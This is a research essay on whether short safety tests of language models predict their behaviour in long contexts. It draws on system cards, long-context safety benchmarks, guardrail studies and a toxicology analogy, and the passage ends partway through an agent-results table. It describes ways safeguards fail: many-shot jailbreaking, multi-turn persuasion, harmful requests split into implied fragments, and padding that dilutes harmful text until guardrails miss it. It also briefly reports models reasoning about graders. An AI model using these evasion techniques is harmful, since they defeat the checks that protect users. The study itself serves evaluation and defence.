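# Why short-context safety evaluations may not predict long-context behavior

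## Context length and the assumption behind short safety tests

Before releasing a language model, developers test its safety largely by sending it requests it should decline and counting how often it helps. Most of these requests are short. In daily use, the same model may read a contract, a software project or a week of conversation before it reaches such a request. Good scores on short inputs are reassuring about these cases only if the model behaves similarly on long inputs. This assumption usually goes unstated, and developers' published safety results provide little evidence for or against it.

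### How a safety test runs

Language models read text in units called tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. A thousand tokens (1k) fill about a page and a half of print, and 128,000 (128k) are about the length of a novel. Context length is the number of tokens in the model's input when it produces a response. That input includes the request, earlier turns of the conversation, any attached documents, and the system prompt, which is the standing instruction a product's operator places before the user's text. The context window is the largest context length a model accepts. Windows now run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and in some models to a million.

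In its commonest form a safety test starts from a fixed list of harmful requests. The tester sends each one at the start of a fresh conversation, collects a single response and passes it to an automated judge, usually a second language model with a written rubric. The refusal rate is the share of requests the model declines. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a judge finds the model fulfilled. (The word "attack" comes from work on jailbreaks, prompts that someone has designed to get round a model's training to refuse, but the measure applies to plain requests as well.)

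These two rates need not add up to 100%, because a model can decline and help in the same response. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the developer's report on its tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, gives examples. The two are versions of one model that differ only in their safeguards. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. Deliberately strict graders marked many of these responses as failures.

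The test behind that finding is typical of its kind. Anthropic sent the model single-turn prompts, meaning one message and one reply, across 16 policy areas and in seven languages. Without a system prompt, 94.67% of the responses were harmless, with a margin of error of 0.73 percentage points. That margin reflects chance variation in which prompts of that sort were sampled. It doesn't measure how the model would answer the same requests at the end of a 100,000-token document, and testing more short prompts would shrink the margin without changing that.

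Testers have good reasons to keep prompts short. A bare request isolates the behavior under test, and a person can quickly check the judge's verdicts. Short prompts are also cheaper. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, so sending 500 requests costs $4 at 1k tokens each, $512 at 128k and $4,000 at a million, before any discount for repeated text.

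### Which lengths developers test

The shortest tests are the public collections of harmful requests. In AdvBench, which Andy Zou and colleagues released in 2023, a request is a single sentence, perhaps ten to thirty tokens. Many requests in HarmBench, from 2024, are about as long, though some come with a passage of supporting text. Benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, start with slightly longer contexts. A task in AgentHarm, also from 2024, is a short paragraph of instructions plus descriptions of the tools. The context then grows as the tools return results. How much it grows depends on what the model does, so the tester does not fully control it.

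The leading developers now run longer tests alongside the short ones. Anthropic supplements its single-turn prompts with multi-turn conversations in which another Claude model plays a user who gradually steers toward harm. Policy experts write this user's persona, aims and tactics. A new suite on influence operations has sixteen scenarios, with ten conversations for each. The company does not give token counts or numbers of turns for these conversations in its sections on harmful requests and child safety. It does report that Fable 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, and it names sustained judgment over a long conversation as an area for improvement.

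Scores on the conversations are lower than scores on single prompts. In child safety, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 99.90% of harmful single-turn requests but behaved appropriately throughout only 84% of conversations, give or take 6 points. This gap does not show whether the model gets worse as a conversation lengthens, because the two figures come from different scenarios with different rubrics, and a conversation fails if any one reply fails. If each reply fails independently with a constant probability *p*, a conversation of *n* replies passes with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. A constant failure rate of 1.7% per reply would therefore produce an 84% pass rate on ten-reply conversations.

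In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, also from September 2026, OpenAI measures refusal rates on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, half of them from an automated attacker whose prompts it had kept out of training. It also runs attackers that adapt to the model's answers over several turns. It plots these attackers' results against the number of attempts allowed, counting the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt. OpenAI describes Astra as much more robust than its predecessor, "including across longer trajectories", but its account of the jailbreak tests doesn't give context lengths.

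Neither of these multi-turn scores could reveal a failure rate that rises and then falls. A model that withstands eleven attempts has also withstood ten, so its success rate can only drop or stay level as the number of attempts grows. The same is true of the share of conversations that are clean throughout as turns accumulate. A score per reply can move in either direction as a conversation continues. OpenAI uses one in its simulated mental-health conversations, reporting the share of the model's messages that comply with policy. Sorting those messages by the context length at each one would show whether later replies are worse than earlier ones, or whether the worst replies come somewhere in the middle.

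OpenAI's simulation of coding work comes closest to realistic lengths. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, kept the preceding conversation fixed in each, and had the new model generate a new final turn. The context lengths therefore match those in real work. An automated monitor flagged 34 of the new turns, or 0.063%, for conduct that a reasonable user would strongly object to, against 73 for the previous model. This is good evidence about the average rate but weak evidence about any particular length, because a pooled rate can hide a range of lengths where the model misbehaves more often. If 2% of the tasks fell in a range where the model misbehaved 1% of the time, that range would produce about 11 of the 34 flags, but the total would not reveal it. Sorting the flags into eight groups by length would help only a little, since each group would hold about four flags on average.

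The misuse safeguards chapter of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) divides its sections on jailbreak robustness by type of harm, with one for cybersecurity and one for chemical and biological harm. The chapter has no separate section on context length, and its structure doesn't show whether Google's testers varied context length within each type of harm.

Anthropic's system cards list long context among the capability tests. The June *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026) uses GraphWalks, a benchmark that fills the context with a description of a network and has the model follow links through it. The July *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic, 2026) and the September card use ProgramBench, a programming benchmark. These benchmarks measure whether a model can still use what it has read when the context is long, not whether it still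 declines requests it would decline at 1k tokens. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9, 2026. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) goes through their system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The card keeps the chapters on harmlessness, agentic safety and alignment.

### What a short test might predict

A tester may know how often a model fails at 1k tokens and want to use that rate to learn about its behavior in longer contexts. The model's length-response curve plots its failure rate *f*(*L*) against context length *L*, with the requests, the judge and everything else held fixed. The claim that "the short test predicts long-context behavior" can mean at least three things about this curve, which are easy to confuse.

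In the most demanding sense, short tests predict long-context behavior when the failure rate *f*(128k) is close to *f*(1k) or can be calculated from it by a known rule. A developer needs this kind of prediction to estimate how many harmful responses a product will give in use.

A customer choosing between two products needs only the ranking to carry over, so that if model A fails less often than model B at 1k tokens, it also does so at 128k. The ranking can hold even when the failure rates measured at 1k are badly wrong for 128k, for instance if both models fail three times as often at the longer length.

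Someone deciding whether to release a model mostly wants assurance that it won't fail more often at any length, up to the full context window, than it did in the test. This upper bound can be loose, and it can include an allowance above the test's failure rate, but it must hold at every length.

If *f*(1k) accurately estimated the failure rate at every length, it would also give an upper bound on failure and correctly rank models that differ by more than the error. But a correct ranking or upper bound doesn't imply that the estimate is accurate. Nor do they imply each other, because a ranking doesn't limit how often models fail, and upper bounds for two models don't determine which is safer at 128k.

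A modest change of context can reverse the safety ranking of two models, as it did in Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of single-turn harmful requests and Opus 5 to 96.34%. On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, Fable 5.1 did better, with 99.53% to Opus 5's 98.54%. Both gaps exceed the margins of error. The claude.ai system prompt contains safety instructions, so its content probably caused the reversal and its length probably matters little. Even so, a customer who had only the first pair of numbers would have picked the model that did worse on claude.ai.

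### An invented curve

The numbers below come from a made-up example in which an evaluator sends a model the same harmful requests at eight context lengths, each double the one before.

| Context length (tokens) | 1k | 2k | 4k | 8k | 16k | 32k | 64k | 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1% | 2% | 4% | 11% | 18% | 12% | 4% | 1% |

A curve is monotonic if it never reverses direction as length grows. This one is non-monotonic because it rises and then falls. Its turning point, the length at which it changes direction, is at or near 16k. If the evaluator accepts a failure rate of up to 5%, the model has a failure band, a range of lengths in which the rate exceeds the acceptable level. The band begins between 4k and 8k and ends between 32k and 64k.

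Suppose the evaluator had tested only at 1k and, as a precaution, at 128k. Both tests would show a 1% failure rate, so the second would seem to confirm the first. The 1k result would correctly predict the rate at 128k, but as an upper bound it would be too low by a factor of eighteen, because the rate reaches 18% at 16k. If users' contexts were spread evenly over the eight lengths, the average failure rate in use would be 6.6%. Testing only at 1k and 128k could also rank models misleadingly. A model with a 3% failure rate at every length would look worse in both tests, even though its failure rate at 16k is one-sixth as high.

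More requests at the tested lengths would not have helped. With 500 requests at 1k, the evaluator sees about 5 failures, and with 5,000 about 50, which is a more precise estimate of the same 1% rate. With 500 requests at 16k, there are about 90 failures. The evaluation missed these because of a gap in its length grid, the set of context lengths at which it was run. Adding lengths does not always fix this. A grid of 1k, 4k, 64k and 128k has twice as many lengths, but the failure rate is still below 5% at each of them.

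### The argument for testing at more lengths

Only evidence can show whether real models have curves like this. The argument for testing at more lengths has five steps, any of which could be false.

1. Safety tests cover few context lengths. This would be false if developers already ran the same requests at many lengths, whether or not they published the results. It is less true than it was. OpenAI's replay of real coding tasks takes in many lengths, although the published rate does not separate them, and simulated conversations produce a spread of lengths as a by-product.

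2. A model's behavior changes with context length. This would be false if length-response curves were flat, within the margin of error, whenever a tester changed the length and nothing else. The system cards offer only hints. When Anthropic reviewed the training of Mythos 5.1, it split the training episodes at their median length and looked for reasoning about a grader that the prompt had not mentioned. The rate differed considerably between the shorter and the longer half. Longer episodes may well involve different or harder tasks, so length need not be the cause. Benchmarks that place unsafe requests in long documents, such as LongSafety, bear on the matter more directly.

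3. The change may reverse direction. This would be false if every curve were monotonic, and then the remedy would be cheap, because tests at the two ends of the window would bound everything in between. The best-known length effect looks monotonic: in many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker fills a long context with examples of harmful compliance so that the model continues the pattern, and more examples generally work better. Noise can also imitate a reversal. Three failures in a hundred at one length, six at the next and four at the one after are no evidence of a turning point.

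4. Failures can therefore lie between the tested lengths or beyond them. The two possibilities need different support. For failures beyond the longest tested length, a curve that keeps rising is enough. Only failures that sit between two safe results require a reversal. The step would also be true but idle if reversals were real and small, say from 1% to 2% and back, or if the failure band lay at lengths that nobody uses. Safeguards outside the model matter here as well. Anthropic and OpenAI both run their main harmful-request tests without the extra safeguards that they apply in production, so a failure in the test is not yet a harmful response in a user's hands.

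5. Denser, planned sampling of lengths would find these failures. This would be false if failure bands were narrower than the spacing of any grid an evaluator could afford. It would also be false if the failures depended on what fills the context, with length only along for the ride, since a tester could then try every length with the wrong kind of text and find nothing. Density has a cost besides money, too. An evaluator who tests twenty lengths, with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each, should expect one alarm even from a model whose curve is perfectly flat. Sampling more densely is therefore useful only with a rule for placing the lengths and a second round of tests, on fresh requests, at any length that looks bad.

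## What should count as the length of a context

Developers measure context windows in tokens, but a longer context usually differs from a shorter one in other ways too. It may contain more harmful text, more harmless text or more turns of conversation, and the model's instructions may be further from its reply. If one of these differences drives the failure rate, a curve of failure rate against token count holds only for contexts that grow in the same way as the tester's. Toxicologists face a similar problem when they decide what to count as a dose.

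### How toxicologists choose a dose measure

The simplest measure of dose is the mass of the substance given. Sager, Kommineni and Castranova (2008), in *Pulmonary response to intratracheal instillation of ultrafine versus fine titanium dioxide*, put particles of a common white pigment into rats' lungs and counted the inflammatory cells. It took 10.7 mg of fine particles to cause as much inflammation as 0.26 mg of ultrafine ones, so the ultrafine powder was 41 times as potent by mass. But a gram of ultrafine powder has about twenty times the surface area of a gram of fine powder. When they measured dose by surface area, the ultrafine powder was at most twice as potent, and the two dose-response curves no longer differed significantly.

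Toxicologists do not always agree on how to measure a dose. Wittmaack (2006), in *In Search of the Most Relevant Parameter for Quantifying Lung Inflammatory Response*, reviewed published data on titanium dioxide and carbon particles and found that several measures worked well, with the number of particles tending to work best. Oberdörster, Oberdörster and Oberdörster (2007), in *Concepts of Nanoparticle Dose Metric and Response Metric*, replied by plotting their own titanium dioxide data in three ways. The curves for fine and ultrafine particles lay several orders of magnitude apart when plotted by particle number, but a single curve fitted both when plotted by surface area. They judge a dose measure by whether it puts different forms of the same substance on one curve.

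The choice of measure also depends on how exposure is spread over time. Under Haber's rule, from the early 1900s, a poisonous gas has a given effect when concentration multiplied by exposure time reaches a constant, so doubling the concentration halves the time needed. For some other substances, the peak matters more than the total. Mielke and Gundert-Remy (2012), in *Physiologically Based Toxicokinetic Modelling as a Tool to Support Risk Assessment*, modeled coumarin, a fragrance ingredient that can damage the liver. The same dose gave the liver the same total exposure whether a person swallowed it or absorbed it through the skin. The peak concentration was 3.6 µg/kg after swallowing, 1.2 µg/kg through the skin, and 0.06 µg/kg when the skin absorbed it slowly. Across eleven rat studies, liver damage grew more severe as the modeled peak rose but showed no systematic relation to the total.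 Mielke and Gundert-Remy therefore saw no health concern in cosmetics that could raise exposure above the tolerable daily intake, a limit derived from studies of swallowed coumarin.

There is no general rule for choosing a measure. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Opinion on the application of physiologically based kinetic (PBK) modelling*, the best measure of exposure inside the body may depend on the chemical and on where it acts.

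### Candidate measures for a context

Applying this to language models is an analogy, not an established method. Total tokens correspond roughly to mass. They are easy to count but may not be what produces the effect, which may depend instead on the amount of harmful text, its share of the context, the number of shots, the number of conversation turns, or the distance between an instruction and the response.

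Padding changes several of these at once. Suppose a 1,000-token context consists of a 100-token harmful passage followed by 900 harmless tokens. A tester can extend it to 100,000 tokens in at least four ways.

| How the context grows | Total tokens | Harmful tokens | Harmful share | Tokens from harmful passage to reply | User turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original context | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 900 | 1 |
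| Padding after the passage | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 99,900 | 1 |
| Padding before the passage | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 900 | 1 |
| Padding before the passage, as 99 earlier turns | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 900 | 100 |
| Whole context repeated 100 times | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10% | 900 (from last copy) | 1 |

A chart of failure rate against tokens would put all four long contexts at the same length. If a system prompt with safety instructions comes first, all four also move those instructions 99,000 tokens further from the reply.

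Turns are a natural measure of a conversation's length, but adding turns changes more than length. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), a simulated user kept pressing models that had refused a harmful request. In one set of conversations with a Llama model, the share of safe replies fell from nearly 100% to about 45% by the eleventh level of depth. Each turn added tokens, but it also added another attempt at persuasion and another of the model's own replies, so the experiment does not show that accumulated context alone caused the decline.

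### Dilution and length in guardrails

The harmful share is the measure researchers have examined most directly. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested guardrails, which are separate classifiers that flag harmful inputs and outputs. They embedded harmful and harmless samples from 17 public benchmarks in Wikipedia text at eight lengths, from 256 to 32,768 words (somewhat more in tokens). They report fifteen sets of results from thirteen classifiers, because they ran two of them in both a strict and a loose setting.

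On average, the guardrails flagged 76.0% of the harmful samples at the shortest length and 25.1% at the longest. Their accuracy on harmless samples fell by only 1.3 percentage points. Longer contexts mostly made the guardrails miss harmful text, although a few guardrails also began giving answers that the researchers' software could not read.

NemotronGuardV2 flagged a smaller share of harmful samples as contexts grew, then partly recovered, although Chen and colleagues describe the decline as monotonic for every guardrail. The share was 64.4% at 256 words, 17.1% at about 4,000, 21.7% at 16,000 and 25.1% at 32,000. With roughly 1,100 harmful samples at each length, chance alone would rarely produce a rise of eight points. Two other guardrails improved by less than three points at the longest lengths, which could be noise.

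Padding makes the context longer and the harmful share smaller, so either could explain the average decline. To separate them, Chen and colleagues ran a control that repeated the harmful sample until it filled the context, which kept the harmful share at 100% at every length. Detection still fell from 85.4% to 67.5%, but this 18-point drop was much smaller than the 51-point drop with padding. They concluded that dilution was the main cause and length a lesser one.

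The control has a weakness: the amount of harmful text grows along with the context. If *A* is the number of harmful tokens and *L* the total, the harmful share is *s* = *A*/*L*. Any two of these determine the third, so no experiment can change length while holding both the amount and the share constant. A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose the log-odds of detection, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a detection rate *p*, depend on all three:

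log-odds = *c* + *a* log₂ *A* + *b* log₂ *s* + *g* log₂ *L*

Doubling the length with padding halves the share of harmful text, so it changes the log-odds by *g* − *b*. Doubling it by repetition doubles the amount of harmful text, so the change is *g* + *a*. The averages that Chen and colleagues report imply changes of about −0.32 per doubling with padding and −0.15 with repetition. If the amount of harmful text has no effect of its own (*a* = 0), length accounts for −0.15 of the −0.32, or nearly half the decline on this scale. If more harmful text makes detection easier, length accounts for more, because the added harmful text in the repetition control partly offsets the effect of length. This is a rough calculation from averages, and Chen and colleagues did not fit such a model, but it shows that the split between dilution and length depends on an assumption about amount that their experiment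 did not test.

Other results in the same work favor dilution as the explanation. In the six guardrails whose internals Chen and colleagues examined, padding lowered the score for "unsafe" relative to "safe", while repetition caused no systematic drop. They suggest that the remaining decline under repetition may come from effects such as limits on the context window. When they hid everything in long inputs except the harmful sample, the six models' detection rate rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. Splitting long inputs into short chunks also restored most of the lost detection, but it caused more false alarms. That result is less informative because a chunk is both shorter and less diluted than the original input.

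The six guardrails' average detection rate for many-shot jailbreaking inputs fell from 93.3% at 4k to 39.4% at 64k. Dilution by harmless text can't explain this drop, because the inputs consist largely of harmful examples. One guardrail usually gave unreadable answers to these inputs, but a single model out of six can account for at most 17 of the 54 points. Perhaps the guardrails overlook the final request among the examples, or perhaps length itself matters more here.

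### Varying the harmful share at a fixed length

Another way to study the harmful share is to vary it while keeping the length constant. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave numbered lists of sentences to three small models, from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families, and asked which sentences were hateful, offensive or toxic. The main inputs were 600 to 6,000 tokens long. The abstract gives the harmful share as 1% to 50%, while the methods section lists 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%. Ghorbanpour and Fraser ran each combination 128 times with newly sampled sentences.

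They report that performance peaked when about a quarter of the input was harmful, and that recall, the share of harmful sentences the model found, fell as inputs grew longer. The peak, which looks like a non-monotonic response to dose, appears only in their overall score, macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for harmful and harmless sentences. The F1 score for a class combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that belong to the class. Recall and precision for harmful sentences both kept improving until those sentences made up 50% of the input, while the models became worse at recognizing harmless ones.

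An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a model is tested on 100 sentences, 25 of them harmful, and has 60% recall and precision on the harmful ones. Its F1 score is 0.60 for harmful sentences and 0.87 for harmless ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.73. If 50 of the sentences are harmful and the model's recall and precision on them rise to 70%, both F1 scores are 0.70, and so is macro-F1. The model is better at finding harmful sentences in the second case, but its macro-F1 is lower. A turning point can therefore come from how a tester scores the response as well as from how the tester measures the dose.

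Ghorbanpour and Fraser also kept the number of harmful sentences constant while adding harmless ones, and both recall and precision fell. They preferred sentence counts to shares because a share mixes two quantities. They also avoided token counts, which vary with wording and with the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Adding harmless sentences both lengthens the input and dilutes the harm, so this test, like padding, can't separate the effects of length and dilution. The fixed-length test rules out length as the cause of its differences, but the amount and the share of harmful text rise together in that test. In *Lost in the Haystack*, Bianchi, Koretsky and Willey (2025) report a similar pattern outside safety, with models having more trouble finding short relevant passages than long ones.

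Both safety studies measure detection, not refusal. A model that overlooks a harmful instruction in a long document won't refuse it, but it may not carry it out either. Poor detection makes a guardrail less safe, but it could make the model that writes the reply either more or less safe.

### When harmless padding matters

Retrieval experiments suggest that the content of padding can matter far more than its length. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) asked a small Qwen model for a secret code stated in its context. With neutral filler, the model answered correctly at least 96% of the time at lengths up to 32,000 tokens. When Liu replaced the filler with similar statements about other codes, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

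Some of those statements gave a different code for the same item, and the average number of these contradictions rose from 0.8 at 512 tokens to 50.5 at 32,768. Performance worsened as contradictions increased even when the context was fixed at 2,048 tokens. Someone who plotted only accuracy against token count could easily have attributed the effect of the contradictions to length.

Liu also measured attention, the weight a model gives each earlier token when it computes the next one. In a single attention calculation, the weight on a relevant token is

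*e*^*z*\* / (*e*^*z*\* + Σ *e*^*z*ⱼ)

where *z*\* is that token's relevance score and the sum covers all the other tokens. Many tokens with low scores add little to the sum, while a few with high scores can take much of the weight. Across five models, attention to the correct statement explained 35% to 58% of the variation in performance, against 2% to 8% for the logarithm of length. Attention is perhaps the nearest equivalent to concentration in a tissue, since it measures how strongly the relevant text registers inside the model. In the guardrail experiments of Chen and colleagues, attention to the harmful passage fell only three- to fivefold while the context grew 128-fold. Liu did not alter attention to see whether performance changed, so the result shows that attention predicts failure but not that it causes it.

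Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put the information needed to solve a problem at the start of the context and the question at the end, with padding between them. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly, but its accuracy in solving them fell by 24.2%. Performance also dropped when the padding was whitespace, and when they masked the padding so that the model couldn't attend to it and only the extra distance remained. Distance can't be the whole explanation, because they saw a similar drop when the information came right before the question.

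Liu disputes the masking test. Masked filler reduced retrieval accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, but the same filler did not reduce it when left visible. One explanation is that masking leaves long gaps between token positions, which models do not encounter in training. But in Liu's own tests, whitespace cut one model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 59.1% to 36.0% at 4,096 tokens. The two sets of findings are compatible if length hurts reasoning more than retrieval. Liu's main results come from one artificial task and models with at most 3 billion parameters, and neither study measured refusals.

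### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison across context lengths keeps the requests, model settings, system prompt, judge, type of padding and number of turns constant. In one test by Chen and colleagues, six guardrails flagged 49% of harmful samples in 32,768 words of computer code but only 27% in the same amount of chat logs. A tester who used code for short contexts and chat logs for long ones would mistake part of that gap for an effect of length.

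Testers who vary the context length also have to choose whether to hold constant a request's relative position or its distance from the reply. They can't do both unless the request is at the very end. A request halfway through a 1,000-token context is about 500 tokens from the reply, but halfway through a 100,000-token context it is about 50,000 tokens away. Chen and colleagues found that guardrails detected harmful prompts better at the edges of the input than in the middle, by 7 points at 256 words and 31 points at 16,000. Results for different positions can therefore diverge as the context grows.

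At least three conditions are useful for testing the effect of the harmful text: a short context (100 harmful tokens out of 1,000 in the example above), a long one with the same amount of harmful text (100 out of 100,000), and a long one with the same share (10,000 out of 100,000). The two long contexts are equally long, so total length cannot explain a difference between their failure rates. If both have the same failure rate as the short context, that is some evidence that length, amount and share all matter little over this range, though their effects could still cancel out.

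### How different doses produce different curves

Suppose a model's failure rate depends only on how many harmful examples it has read. One tester lengthens the context by adding harmful examples and finds that the failure rate rises. Another keeps one harmful example, adds neutral text, and finds that the rate stays the same. Both results are correct, and both testers would plot them against "context length", even though only the first tester changed the number of harmful examples.

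The choice of dose can create a turning point. For example, a tester might start with 2,000 tokens of harmless instructions and add 40 harmful examples of 250 tokens each, which raises the harmful share of the context to 83% at 12,000 tokens. If the tester then adds neutral text to reach 120,000 tokens, the share falls to 8%. If the failure rate depends only on the harmful share and rises with it, the curve against tokens will rise until 12,000 and then fall. A curve against share would have no such reversal, because the reversal comes from how the tester built the contexts.

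Changing the unit can make a turning point appear or disappear only when one measure rises while the other falls or stays level. If every shot has the same length, shots and tokens rise together, so switching between them stretches or compresses the curve without changing its direction. Testers can check whether a turning point depends on the unit if they record the harmful tokens, harmful share, shots, turns and distances for every context and plot the same results against each measure, as Oberdörster and colleagues did with their particles.

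## Whether short-context scores have matched long-context scores

Since 2025, several groups of researchers have tested the same models on the same requests in short and long contexts. Their results show how well short-context scores predict long-context failure rates, the ranking of models, and an upper bound on failure. Failure rates usually rose with context length, by amounts that varied widely between models. Short-context scores predicted rankings better, though with many exceptions, and short-context failure rates were poor upper bounds on long-context ones.

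### Adding a document to the request

In *LongSafety* (2025), Lu, Cheng and colleagues tested 16 models of the 2024 generation on 1,543 cases. Each case pairs a text from the web, averaging 5,424 words, with an instruction that puts the text to harmful use. Paid workers wrote three instructions for each text, and the researchers kept the one most likely to produce an unsafe response. The instructions cover six kinds of task: answering questions, writing new text, brainstorming, summarizing, rewriting and playing a role.

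Each model received every instruction alone, placed before the document, and placed after it. The judge consisted of three copies of GPT-4o mini, each with a different job, including one that summarized the document. It judged 92% of 500 test samples correctly.

All 16 models were safe less often when a document came with the instruction. On average, they were safe in 69.6% of cases with the instruction alone and 35.2% with a document. The size of the drop varied between models, as six of them show.

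| Model | Safe, instruction alone | Safe, with document | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% | −12.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 76.8% | −17.2 |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | −33.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.6% | 25.9% | −29.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 44.7% | 20.1% | −24.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2% | 13.4% | −60.8 |

No fixed correction converts a model's score on bare instructions into its score with documents. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B scored nearly the same on bare instructions, but with documents GPT-4o was safe three times as often as Llama.

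Part of the gap comes from the scoring. With a document, a case counts as safe only if the model responds safely in both positions, whereas the bare instruction is tested with a single response. If the document had no effect and the two responses were independent, a model with a safe rate of 70% would score 0.7² = 49% under the stricter rule. Applying the same calculation to all 16 models reduces the average from 69.6% to 50.6%, so the rule could account for up to 19 of the 34 points. It could explain all of Mixtral's drop, since 44.7% squared is 20.0%, but not all of Llama 3.1 8B's, since that model would still have scored 55%.

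The document's content matters as well as its length. In 400 cases, Lu and colleagues gave four models the same instructions with random words, an unrelated document or the original document, all of equal length. Every model was least safe with the original document.

They also took 200 cases with documents of more than 8,000 words and cut them down to their most relevant paragraphs. The two Llama models became steadily less safe as the researchers put more of the document back. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe between no document and 500 words, then changed little up to the full length. For those two models, a test with 500 well-chosen words would have predicted the long-context score fairly well, while a test with the bare instruction would not. (The paragraphs put back later were also less relevant, so this experiment does not fully separate length from content.)

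Short-context scores were more useful for identifying risky tasks. Averaged over the models, role-playing and question answering were the safest tasks both without a document (84% and 80%) and with one (48% and 46%). The other four tasks ranged from 55% to 68% without a document and from 24% to 30% with one.

### Stated and implied requests

The documents in LongSafety are short by current standards. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with up to 64k tokens of text from books. It used 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. In one condition, the context contains the request word for word. In the other three, it contains two to four incomplete statements that together imply the request, so the model has to infer the request before it can recognize the harm.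 Every prompt ends with the same neutral question.

A judge scored each response from 1 to 5, and Fu and colleagues counted every score below 5 as safe. This standard is generous because a response that gives some prohibited content without fulfilling the request can score 4, so the safe rates can be higher than the refusal rates.

| Share of safe responses | No added text | 16k | 64k |
|---|---|---|---|
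| Stated requests, average of 15 models | 99.9% | 95.9% | 94.5% |
| Implied requests, average of 15 models | 55.6% | 43.2% | 41.9% |
| Implied requests, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.7% | 73.7% | 71.0% |
| Implied requests, GPT-oss-120b | 91.3% | 58.3% | 40.0% |

For stated requests, the short test predicted the behavior of 14 of the 15 models well. They were still safe at least 91% of the time at 64k. The exception was Gemini 3 Flash, whose safe rate fell from 100% to 72% at 16k and 55% at 64k. That drop accounts for more than half of the average decline across the models.

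Results for implied requests were more mixed. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost less than four points between no added text and 64k, which could easily be chance with 300 responses at each length. GPT-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, lost 51 points. It had scored as the safer model without added text, so anyone who tested only at that length would have wrongly expected it to be safer at 64k too.

Switching from stated to implied requests lowered the average safety score by 44 points with no added text, and adding 64k tokens of text then lowered it by only another 14. A short test of plainly worded requests would have missed most of these failures even if length had no effect.

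Fu and colleagues also tested whether the models could piece the statements together. For each harmful request, they wrote a harmless one from the same field, split it up in the same way and measured how often the model recovered it. GPT-oss-20b, a smaller relative of GPT-oss-120b, recovered 95% to 100% of the harmless requests at every length, but at 64k only 40% to 53% of its responses to the harmful ones were safe. GPT-oss-120b and Gemini 3 Flash also recovered at least 95% of the harmless requests. Fu and colleagues conclude that trouble piecing the statements together cannot explain the low safe rates.

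The control with harmless versions is arguably more useful for interpreting safe responses than unsafe ones. A response gets the top harm score only if it fulfills the request, so an unsafe response already shows that the model had put the pieces together. But a model that lost track of the statements in 64k tokens would also look safe, because it couldn't fulfill the request. The control makes that explanation unlikely for these three models. The evidence is weaker for stated requests, where GPT-oss-20b's accuracy on harmless counterparts fell from 95% to 75% as the context grew. Some of its 99% safe rate at 64k may therefore reflect requests that it overlooked. However, all the accuracies are multiples of 5%, which suggests a set of perhaps twenty items, so the fall could be due to chance.

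Even for a single model, scores fell by different amounts with different sets of requests. When Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 requests from HarmBench, GPT-oss-120b started at 94% for implied requests, close to its 91% with AdvBench. At 64k, it scored 69% with HarmBench and 40% with AdvBench. A rule for estimating long-context scores from short-context ones would have to account for the requests as well as the model.

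GPT-oss-120b has a setting for how much effort it spends on reasoning before it responds. With no added text, its safe rate on implied requests was nearly the same at medium effort (91%) and high effort (92%). At 64k, the rates were 40% at medium effort and 63% at high effort. A developer who tested only short contexts would have seen almost no safety benefit from high effort.

### Agent tasks with padding

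In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested agents rather than chat, at context lengths up to and beyond 200K tokens. They used 44 harmful tasks from AgentHarm and harmless counterparts, and lengthened the context with padding. The tasks were easy because they came with step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to use first, so a drop in performance would probably come from the padding rather than the task.

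The researchers measured the refusal rate and scored how much of the task the agent completed, from 0 to 1. On harmful tasks, a higher completion score means more harm. The main results are from tests with random tokens placed after the task.

| Model | Refusal rate, harmful tasks | Completion, harmful tasks | Completion, harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | About 5% without padding, nearly 40% at 200K, lower again at 800K | Falls to a third by 200K | 80% without padding, 40% at 200K, lower still at 800K |
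| Grok 4 Fast | About 80% without padding, then about 10% or 40% at 200K | Drops sharply between 50K and 100K | Drops sharply between 50K and 100K, to zero at 200K |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Mostly 10–20%, with a jump near the limit of its window | Rises slightly up to 50K, then returns to its starting level | Falls by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | Very high up to 150K, the longest padding tested | Low throughout, with a slight fall | Stable up to 10K, not tested beyond |

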